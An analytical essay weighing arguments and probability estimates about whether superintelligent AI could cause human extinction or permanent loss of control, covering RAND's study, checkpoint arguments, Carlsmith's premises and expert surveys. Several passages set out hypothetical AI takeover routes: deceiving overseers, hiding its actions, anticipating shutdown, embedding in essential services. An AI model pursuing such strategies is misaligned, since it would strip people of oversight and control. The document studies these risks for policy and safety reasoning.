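| Large but recoverable harm | AI does serious damage before people stop it | No |
| Permanent loss of control | AI takes control or receives it, and people can never get it back | Yes |
| Extinction | Every group of survivors dies, wherever they live | Yes |

Each row needs its own evidence. If an AI shut down a country's banks for a week, that would show that AI can do serious damage, but not that people would be unable to repair it.

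Extinction would be especially hard to cause. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments we live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Our ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to fail.

A critic who proved that AI could never kill everyone would not refute the claim that a superintelligent AI would succeed in harming humanity, because people could still permanently lose control.

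### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025, RAND, a research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, who worked with an engineer and a mathematician, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and set aside whether it would try.

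Vermeer's team mostly compared the size of each threat with the size and spread of the human population. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A few thousand might be enough to revive the species, and a disease would have to kill 99.99995% of people to leave only about 4,000. The team still considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but a deliberate and far more extreme change to the climate might not.

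Vermeer's verdict is that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause but is not out of the question. The hypothesis therefore didn't quite survive, although his article is mostly reassuring. His team also identified four things that an AI would need:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to get people's help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
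- the ability to carry on without people once society started to collapse

The team concluded that an AI would fail if it lacked any one of the items on their list. This list may be the most useful part of the study, because people can check whether AI systems are acquiring them.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objects that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three threats that people already know about. One commenter answers that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should name one the team had missed. Some limits apply to any opponent, such as how many people there are and how far apart they live, but a list of known threats can omit threats nobody has discovered yet. A list made in 1900 of ways to destroy a city would have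 left out nuclear fission. Vermeer's study is good evidence that the known routes to extinction are hard, but much weaker evidence about routes that only a superintelligence would find.

The Observatory's better objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, with a population of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in every 7,800 of the country's inhabitants. This example leaves out the rest of the invasion. The occupation also lasted only five years, because other countries' armies defeated Germany, and an existential catastrophe has to be permanent. But if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no other countries to defeat it. The Observatory adds that such an AI could then cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked, though it would still need a motive.

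Vermeer's team started with a weapon and worked out how many people would survive it. Sienicki and Sienicki instead start with a failure, such as an AI acting on the wrong goal, and ask how it could spread, why nobody would stop it, and why survivors could not recover. Each step needs its own argument, and they deliberately give no probability for the whole sequence.

The two studies appear to disagree about intent, but both can be right. Vermeer says none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki say catastrophe requires no intention to harm anyone. Extinction would require a determined effort to find the last isolated communities, but people could lose control to a system that did not intend to harm them.

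### Losing without foreseeing the moves

Someone playing Stockfish can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. Anyone who could reliably predict them would play as well as Stockfish does. For the same reason, proponents don't have to describe exactly how a superintelligence would win, and critics who find a flaw in one takeover scenario have only weak evidence that it would fail.

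But people are sure that Stockfish will win because it has beaten strong players again and again from an equal starting position. Nobody has watched a superintelligence fight humanity, and the starting position wouldn't be equal. If Stockfish had only a king and its opponent had a full set of pieces, anyone who knew the basic checkmates could beat it. Humanity would start with almost all the armies, factories and money. A proponent has to argue that a superintelligence could acquire enough of them before people realized they were in a contest.

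Speed would help, because a system that thought a hundred times as fast as people would get more than three months of planning into each day that a government spent deciding what to do. Numbers would help too, since Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run millions of copies. The copies could share what they learned, while the governments and companies opposing them would keep secrets from one another. The copies would have this advantage only if they wanted the same thing and trusted each other, which isn't guaranteed.

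Better science could produce technology that people had no defense against. It could also produce things people badly wanted, and offering those might be a safer way for an AI to gain influence. The Observatory points out that an AI with money could hire people, so persuasion need not depend on an irresistible speech.

Such advantages make it likely that a superintelligence would make better decisions than its opponents, but whether better decisions are enough to win depends on the contest. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the case by saying that these advantages would make it "virtually impossible" for people to regain control, which is too strong.

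### Where more intelligence stops helping

In tic-tac-toe, the most intelligent being imaginable can't beat a careful child, because perfect play on both sides always ends in a draw. Many other tasks also have diminishing returns to intelligence, because a competent person already gets close to the best possible result.

Chaotic processes are another example. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of size E and starts with an error of size e, the forecast stays useful for

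2 × log₂(E / e) days.

Measuring the weather a thousand times as precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and a million times as precisely by about 40. If politics and markets behave similarly, a superintelligence couldn't rely on a detailed plan for a long chain of events. But it might not need to, just as a driver can stay on the road by correcting the steering without predicting every gust of wind. Chaos is a bigger problem for an elaborate secret plan than for a system that can watch what happens and adjust.

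The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think few real tasks are like chess, which computers play far better than people. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good teams of forecasters using simple software already come close to the irreducible error, which is the error nobody could eliminate with the available information.

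Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate election forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they hadn't meant a biological maximum. They said that people forecast better with better data and tools, including AI, and that they would compare a superhuman forecaster with people who use those tools. This comparison is fair as long as people can rely on the tools, but it is less reassuring if the tool is the system they are trying to resist.

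In a 2025 essay with the same title as the newsletter, they argue more broadly that the important property is power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. A brilliant system with no money, no equipment and nobody willing to act on its advice has little power. In a follow-up that September, they added that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, building chip factories and running clinical trials takes time however good the plans are.

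Intelligence is distinct from power, so an AI that is smarter than people isn't necessarily unstoppable. But intelligence is also a way of getting power. Humans have power over chimpanzees because of their intelligence, not because they started with more resources. Companies also have commercial reasons to give AI systems the money, access and authority they lack, since agents that can do more are easier to sell.

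Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the risk arises when organizations deploy AI, which leaves many opportunities to control it, and they don't think control looks particularly hard. But the models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 did so during tests, so some of the risk comes before deployment.

Delay could also help either side. If a superintelligence took ten years to build what it needed, people would have ten years to notice, but the system could use those years to become more trusted. It couldn't wait forever, because companies often replace their models and a replacement might have different goals. That could push it to act early, while its chances were still poor.

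### What two current measurements can tell us

Humanity would also have AI on its side. Hacking is the best place to look for evidence of how attackers and defenders compare, because current AI systems are already good at it. The best-studied case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 organizations was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million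 of free use, so the organizations may have found more partly because they searched more. In curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also got mixed results. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

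The seven months measure the model's distance from a trend line, not from superintelligence. They do show that a dangerous skill can jump ahead between one model and the next, which leaves defenders less time to prepare. The case also shows that giving defenders the strongest model first can protect them. That worked because Anthropic decided who could use the model. If a superintelligence were acting on its own, the strongest system would be the attacker, and defenders would have to rely on weaker systems or on copies of it that might share its goals. Defenders would be in a far better position if their best system were three months behind than if it were years behind.

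A biology experiment gives a more reassuring, though narrower, result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with only the internet. The participants spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Of the 77 with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

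With nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval still included the possibility of no benefit. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The models often gave them wrong details, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

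This is good evidence that high scores on biology tests don't automatically lead to results in the laboratory. Vermeer's list reflects the same problem, because an AI that needs physical work done has to control equipment or find capable people. But the trial measured how much models from mid-2025 helped beginners, who had to know what to ask and do all the work themselves. A superintelligence could work with experts and would make fewer mistakes itself. The trial is therefore very weak evidence about what a superintelligence could achieve, and would be even if the AI group had done twice as well.

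Neither measurement covers the skills most relevant to a loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting being switched off. Nearly every proponent would agree with this judgment about current systems.

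### Whether humanity would get many chances to stop it

Many critics accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous but think people would have many chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the economy, let it access terrible weapons and then fail to turn it off. The critics argue that people could step in at each of these points and so can prevent the catastrophe.

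Steven Pinker would stop a malevolent, all-powerful computer at the earliest checkpoint: "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, relied on the last checkpoint in 2016 when he suggested that people would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

The argument infers that an AI with an opportunity to harm humanity would be able to use it. A critic who replies that the AI would have to get past many checkpoints has to show that one mistake wouldn't defeat them all. If each of five checkpoints has a 50% chance of stopping the AI, and they are independent, all five fail only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But they could easily fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AI deceives everyone who could stop it, in which case no checkpoint works, and that otherwise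 each checkpoint works five times in six. Each one still has a 50% chance of working overall, but all five now fail about 40% of the time.

Swoboda and colleagues are pessimistic about every checkpoint after someone has built a superintelligence. They argue that it would find its own resources, anticipate any attempt to turn it off and embed itself so deeply in essential services that shutting it down would do great damage. Much of this is built into Bostrom's definition, which is the problem Burden pointed out. The definition supports the prediction that a superintelligence would look for a way past each checkpoint, but it doesn't show that a way always exists, just as being better at chess doesn't let a player checkmate with only a king.

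One of the later checkpoints, whether an AI could survive without people, deserves more weight than they give it. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and so would want to preserve them. While that dependence lasted, killing everyone would be suicidal. But the AI could still take control, since rulers also depend on the people they rule. And the dependence would end once machines could do all that work, which companies have strong reasons to build them to do.

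Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising, but it requires people to recognize the danger and agree to stop. They doubt that people would do either, and note that no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. That shows people can know they have a chance to stop and not take it, but one unsuccessful request doesn't show that laws or treaties would fail, particularly if the evidence of danger were much stronger by then.

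Turning a system off also takes preparation. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue for comprehensive emergency plans for when human oversight fails to constrain an AI. The answer to Schmidt's question is more likely to be yes if somebody has the job of noticing a loss of control, the authority to act and a way to keep hospitals running after a shutdown.

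People might also have to defeat more than one harmful superintelligence. If each had only a 10% chance of winning, the chance that at least one of seven would win would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A critic can reply that people would learn from each failed attempt and make the next one harder. That would require the early attempts to be obvious and survivable.

### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control

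Most checkpoints are based on the assumption that an AI turns against people at a particular moment, when they can respond. Sienicki and Sienicki describe another route, in which people hand over one decision after another because AI makes those decisions better or more cheaply. Even if each step is sensible, together they could leave people formally in charge but unable to understand, challenge or reverse what the systems do. The success claim refers to human resistance, but in this case there might be hardly any.

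Evidence against a sudden takeover therefore doesn't rule out a gradual one. Sienicki and Sienicki keep the two apart with a formula, which in simpler notation is

total risk = c × (1 − q) + g.

Here c is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, q is the chance that humanity then avoids every permanent outcome, and g is the chance of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe. If c is 20%, q is 90% and g is 5%, to use invented numbers, the total chance of a permanent loss is 7%. Even if a study like RAND's proved that humanity would recover from every such catastrophe, the total would only fall to 5%.

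Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly. If they are right, a sudden takeover is less likely, but the likelihood of a gradual one falls by less. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that a slow transformation can still be different in kind from earlier ones. People decided how societies adapted to electricity over decades, but AI could take over the decisions about how to adapt to it.

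The gradual route has its own weak point, which is that people might reverse it. People often take back decisions they have delegated when they are unhappy with the results. Slow change would give them years to do this, and many would have good reason to object because they had lost money, jobs or status. A proponent has to explain why they would fail to reverse course, for example because countries that gave up their AI systems would fall behind their rivals, or because nobody still knew how to do the work.

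People can test this now, unlike a takeover by a superintelligence. A hospital or a ministry could switch off its AI systems for a week and see whether it still functions, or try to replace one company's system with another's. If such exercises became harder every year, that would be evidence that people were losing control, even if every system was behaving perfectly.

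## How to combine the four claims into a probability

Anyone who has a view on each of the four claims can combine those views by multiplying:

P(catastrophe) = P(S) × P(M | S) × P(W | S and M)

S means that people reach superintelligence by some chosen date, M that it has goals that harm humanity, and W that it wins. The vertical bar means "given". The four claims reduce to three factors because the trajectory claim implies the possibility claim. For example, suppose someone is 90% sure that superintelligence is possible and thinks that, if it is, people have a 50% chance of reaching it by 2100. That person's P(S) is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%.

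### Why the later factors are conditional

Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of having harmful goals. The chance that a superintelligence with harmful goals will ever exist is then 2%. This person might reasonably answer "2%" when asked how likely it is that a superintelligence will want to harm us. But using 2% instead of 20% as the second factor would count the doubt about arrival twice and make the final risk ten times too small.

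Real forecasts change a lot with the condition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI by then matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work, the figure is 10%. Someone who expects slow progress and has the 2% world in mind when judging the later factors will underestimate them. (Neither figure fits directly into the formula, because such a catastrophe isn't the same as an existential one.)

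The condition can also lower a factor. For example, if superintelligence arrives only in 2090, developers will have had decades to learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend. The third factor must also be conditional, because the systems that try to take control will tend to be those likely to succeed.

### How much confidence a dismissal needs

Suppose a critic who dismisses the argument thinks the total risk is below 0.1%. If the critic accepts a 20% chance of motive and a 50% chance of success, a superintelligence would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe. To get the total below 0.1%, the critic has to be more than 99% sure that nobody will reach superintelligence by the chosen date.

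A critic who gives 1% for motive and 10% for success puts the risk at 0.1% even if superintelligence is certain. This critic does not need to argue that superintelligence is impossible or that progress will stall.

| Motive, given superintelligence | Success, given both | Risk if superintelligence is certain | Highest chance of superintelligence that keeps the risk to 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
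| 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 100% |

A critic can also reach the same 0.1% by spreading the doubt evenly and giving each of the three factors 10%. Being 90% sure of something sounds much more modest than being 99% sure, but this critic has to be 90% sure three times, and has to make the second and third forecasts on the assumption that the earlier ones were wrong.

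### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks how likely it is that all of the following will be true by 2070:

1. People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Building systems that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
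4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each of his six premises a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. He put the probability that all six are true at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. If the six probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 61% to give 5% and about 68% to give 10%, so raising each one by about seven percentage points doubles the estimate. Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable" and warns that he is assigning subjective probabilities to imprecise claims.

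His first premise is easier to satisfy than one that requires superintelligence, because the systems need to excel only at some important tasks. But his estimate leaves out everything after 2070 and every catastrophe that people cause by misusing AI.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, work in the other direction. Their argument has two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then list four ways in which one of the premises could turn out false:

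- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming that powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The calculation therefore multiplies the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. Cappelen and his co-authors work it out for several imaginary people, who give each way of surviving these chances of working if the earlier ones have failed:

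| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by only a factor of nine about each way of surviving. Somebody unsure whether each chance is 5% or 25% gets anything from 32% to 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which is an arithmetic slip.)

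Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working to keep the risk under 5%. That isn't outlandish, so a moderately hopeful person can end up below their figure. But getting the risk below 0.1% from the same starting point requires giving alignment or oversight a 99.5% chance, which is much harder to defend.

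Their numbers aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years instead of about fifty. The numbers also include near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a future in which AI systems govern while leaving people much personal freedom. In this report, such a future counts as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent.

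### Whether the four ways cover every safe future

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list. His example is a world with many superintelligent systems, some or all of them misaligned and none under human control. If one tried to take over, the others might stop it, and humanity would then have survived without a plateau, successful alignment or human oversight. He says that adding a fifth category called "everything else" doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they haven't thought of.

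Dung concludes that counting ways to survive gives an upper bound on the risk, since leaving any out makes the risk look too high. An argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, since it omits other routes to catastrophe. Dung suggests using both. If the lower bound were higher than the upper one, at least one of the estimates would be wrong. The suggestion is good, but the bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are right. Both calculations would also need to cover the same period and outcomes.

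In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound and say they are happy to add a fifth way of surviving, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list.

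The comparison inspires too much confidence in their list, because people have a lot of experience of friends missing parties and none of superintelligence. But the effect of an omission is easy to calculate. If a missing fifth way would save humanity half the time when the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%. To cut the risk to a tenth of the original 6.25%, the missing way would have to work 90% of the time.

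It isn't clear that having many superintelligences would be so reliable. If each superintelligence had a 20% chance of being aligned (an invented figure), humanity would have a 20% chance of surviving with only one. With many that bargained peacefully, the aligned fifth might secure about a fifth of all resources, which would be plenty for us. But Cappelen and colleagues note that the systems might fight instead, that the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and that the aligned ones might be weaker because alignment had made them somewhat less capable.

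### How multiplication goes wrong

Splitting an event into more steps can make it look as unlikely as anyone wants. A letter has to get from the postbox into a sack, then onto a van, then to a sorting office and so on. Somebody who cautiously gave each of ten steps a 90% chance would conclude that the letter had a 35% chance of arriving, although nearly all letters arrive. A letter already in the sack will almost certainly reach the van, so most of the ten probabilities should be close to 100%. People hesitate to give such high numbers for uncertain events, and the errors compound when the numbers are multiplied. Caution about giving very low numbers can also inflate a risk, because someone who says 10% when the evidence supports 1% makes the product ten times too large.

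Someone who assigns 50% to every claim out of ignorance gets a different probability of catastrophe from each list of claims. The formula with three factors gives 12.5%, Cappelen and colleagues' four ways of surviving give 6.25%, and six premises like Carlsmith's give 1.6%. This person knows equally little in all three cases, so assigning 50% to each claim isn't a neutral way to express ignorance.

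Another error is to treat related uncertainties as independent. Suppose someone equally trusts a critic who gives each of the three factors 10% and a proponent who gives each 90%. The average for each factor is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But the critic's overall probability is 0.1% and the proponent's is 72.9%, so the average of the two is 36.5%, almost three times as much.

The second answer is correct, because the arrival of superintelligence would be evidence that the proponent was right. The proponent thought it nine times as likely as the critic did, so trust in the proponent should rise from 50% to 90%. This raises the chance of harmful goals, given superintelligence, from 50% to 82%.

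A more confident critic has a smaller version of the same problem. Someone who gives all three factors 10% may be relying on a single idea, such as Pinker's view that intelligence is a collection of separate gadgets. Suppose this critic allows a 5% chance that the idea is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the factors would be 50%, 20% and 50%. The combined probability rises from 0.1% to about 0.35%, and most of it comes from the possibility that the critic is mistaken.

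Optimists can make this mistake about ways of surviving, which can all fail for the same reason, just as the checkpoints against a superintelligence can. Cappelen and colleagues' method allows for this, but only if the person using it imagines the earlier failures before estimating the next probability.

### What AI researchers and forecasters say

Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports on the latest, which she and her colleagues ran in 2024 with 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Some 72% wanted research on AI safety to have a higher priority. Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher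 today.

In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the survey framed its questions. This 13-point difference is a good reason to treat the figures as rough. But more than a third of respondents gave at least 10% with every wording, so the difference doesn't show that nearly all AI researchers consider the risk negligible.

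Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, so it helps to ask forecasters too. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes a project whose AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The human experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave 1% by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These figures are lower than many researchers' answers in the Grace survey, but they cover a shorter period and leave out a loss of control in which few people die.

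Individual estimates vary much more. Alexander reports that Geoffrey Hinton has given a range of 10% to 50%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and started a nonprofit to warn about AI, says about 80%.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Pinker is unimpressed by such figures. He notes in his November essay that Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from one in five to one in three. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduces a podcast interview with Pinker by asking where these "precise-sounding estimates" come from. The suspicion is that people base them on a mood rather than on any measurement.

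Harford shares some of this doubt and quotes Hinton's admission that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them make specific predictions with deadlines and then waiting to see who was right. That doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to check.

Forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked against what happens, which is one reason the forecasting project Harford describes includes them. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 70%. People who do badly on such questions deserve less trust on the bigger one. Doing well on them is weaker evidence of good judgment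 about the bigger one, because a superintelligence might cause harm in ways that a smaller disaster, such as a power grid failure, doesn't.

The complaint is right about precision, because no one can tell from the evidence whether the probability is 20% or 33%. A policy that made sense at only one of those figures would be fragile. But the difference between 20% and 0.1% is large in practice, and arguments can help show which is closer to the truth. Carlsmith points out that people often bet on the future through their actions, even when nobody writes down a forecast. For example, a government that does nothing about AI is betting that the risk is small.

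Separating the factors also makes an estimate easier to examine and revise. Someone who says "60% for arrival, 50% for harmful goals and 50% for success" has given the same total as someone who says only "I'm at 15%", but a critic can ask why harmful goals are as likely as not, and new evidence about training can change that one number.

### What the probability implies for action

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks people can decide whether to take precautions without settling on a precise probability. He argues that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence, that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, and that it would be reasonable to give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. In his view, if there is even a 1% chance that people will build a technology within a decade that we can't be confident of surviving, the danger is credible and close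 enough to warrant urgent investigation and spending on precautions.

This argument depends on much weaker claims than Yudkowsky and Soares's. Its 1% is a value for P(S) over a short period, not a probability of catastrophe. It gives no values for the other two factors, only the phrase "can't be confident of surviving". If the product of those two factors were 10%, the risk of catastrophe within the decade would be 0.1%.

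A critic can deny even the 1%. Superintelligence hasn't arrived in any past decade, so the critic can argue that anyone who thinks the next one is different has to show why. Chappell answers that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade that follows surprising progress and in which serious experts think it could be near. The critic can also object to spending more on precautions, arguing that AI companies and governments already take the danger seriously, or that research on a machine nobody has built is bound to be ineffective. These objections could be right even if the risk were 10%.

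The most general objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous losses shouldn't determine our decisions. If people choose by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size, a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people alive is an expected loss of less than a hundredth of a life. But if the loss also includes 10^16 people who would otherwise have lived in the future, the expected loss is 10,000 lives. Under this rule, anyone could justify demanding a fortune by inventing a story with enough victims. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and they disagree about how to solve it.

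The objection is strong against somebody who says "the probability doesn't matter, because the stakes are infinite", but weak against a risk of 1%, or even 0.1%. Counting only people alive today, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, and people routinely insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. So the critic still has to argue that the risk is tiny, not just that the argument for it is probably wrong.

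The value of a precaution depends on how much it lowers the risk. A measure that cut the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.09% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, which would justify a lot of research and emergency planning. A permanent worldwide ban would probably lower the risk by more, but it would also prevent whatever cures and wealth advanced AI might have brought, so justifying it would take a higher estimate of the risk or better evidence that milder measures wouldn't work.

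Sometimes it isn't clear whether a precaution lowers the risk. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology hadn't stopped it. Because nothing happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, but the story shows that knowing the stakes are high isn't enough to decide which precautions to take.

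Deciding when to act is also difficult. In a commentary on Cappelen and colleagues' paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, which rules out policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. She argues that if the danger grows slowly, no single year of AI development will raise the risk enough to break the rule. Cappelen and colleagues answer that each year's development also makes the next harder to stop, because society comes to depend on the technology. A government that applied the rule properly would count that effect and act while stopping was still practical.

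## What critics and proponents each have to justify

Critics who say that a superintelligent AI will not harm humanity are putting the probability close to zero, and they have to justify that forecast. Rejecting the arguments for the danger isn't enough, because a bad argument for a danger doesn't show that the danger is absent. A mushroom picker who rejects a friend's reasons for calling a mushroom poisonous still has no reason to think it is safe to eat. It is reasonable to read every published estimate of the risk and believe none of them, but someone who is unconvinced in this way could still privately put the risk at 0.1% or at 30%.

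Newport admits that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, but in the first numbered point of the same essay he says that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI." Nearly everyone agrees with this if he means that they can't do it today. But if he means that they won't do it in the next several years, he is making a confident forecast, which not knowing what is possible can't support. Proponents make the same mistake when they conclude that superintelligence would kill us because nobody has shown that it would be safe.

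### Häggström's two hypotheses

In 2016 Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi gave a seminar in Gothenburg that criticized Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by their colleague Olle Häggström, a mathematician. All three agreed that superintelligence was possible in principle. They disagreed about whether people could reach it within a century or so. In a blog post the following year, Häggström put the disagreement as two hypotheses:

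- **H1:** superintelligence is hard, and human technology won't reach it by 2100 except by extreme luck.
- **H2:** superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can reach it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

According to Häggström, Lappin and Dubhashi treated H1 as true until somebody built the machine, and dismissed all other evidence for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility". He thinks this misuses an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can prove it, so the two sides of that question need different kinds of evidence. Häggström sees no such difference between H1 and H2. Someone who disliked H1 could just as easily say that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a definite obstacle, such as a theorem, and that everyone should accept H2 until somebody produces it. He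 considers the two rules equally arbitrary and wants people to treat the hypotheses symmetrically.

He is right that the burden is symmetrical, but that doesn't make the hypotheses equally likely. Forecasts that a particular technology will arrive by a particular date often fail, so a critic could reasonably start by giving H2 less than a 50% chance. Still, a low probability for one hypothesis means a high probability for the other, so anyone who gives H2 a 1% chance has to justify being 99% sure of H1.

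In a later exchange on Facebook, Dubhashi raised a better objection, asking whether people must compute the probability of every crazy scenario before calling other things more pressing. His example was a black hole created at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, destroying the world. Häggström answered that physicists had done that work. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published strong arguments that the risk was tiny, partly because cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years and the dense stars they hit are still there. Nobody has published a comparable argument that the risk from superintelligence is tiny.

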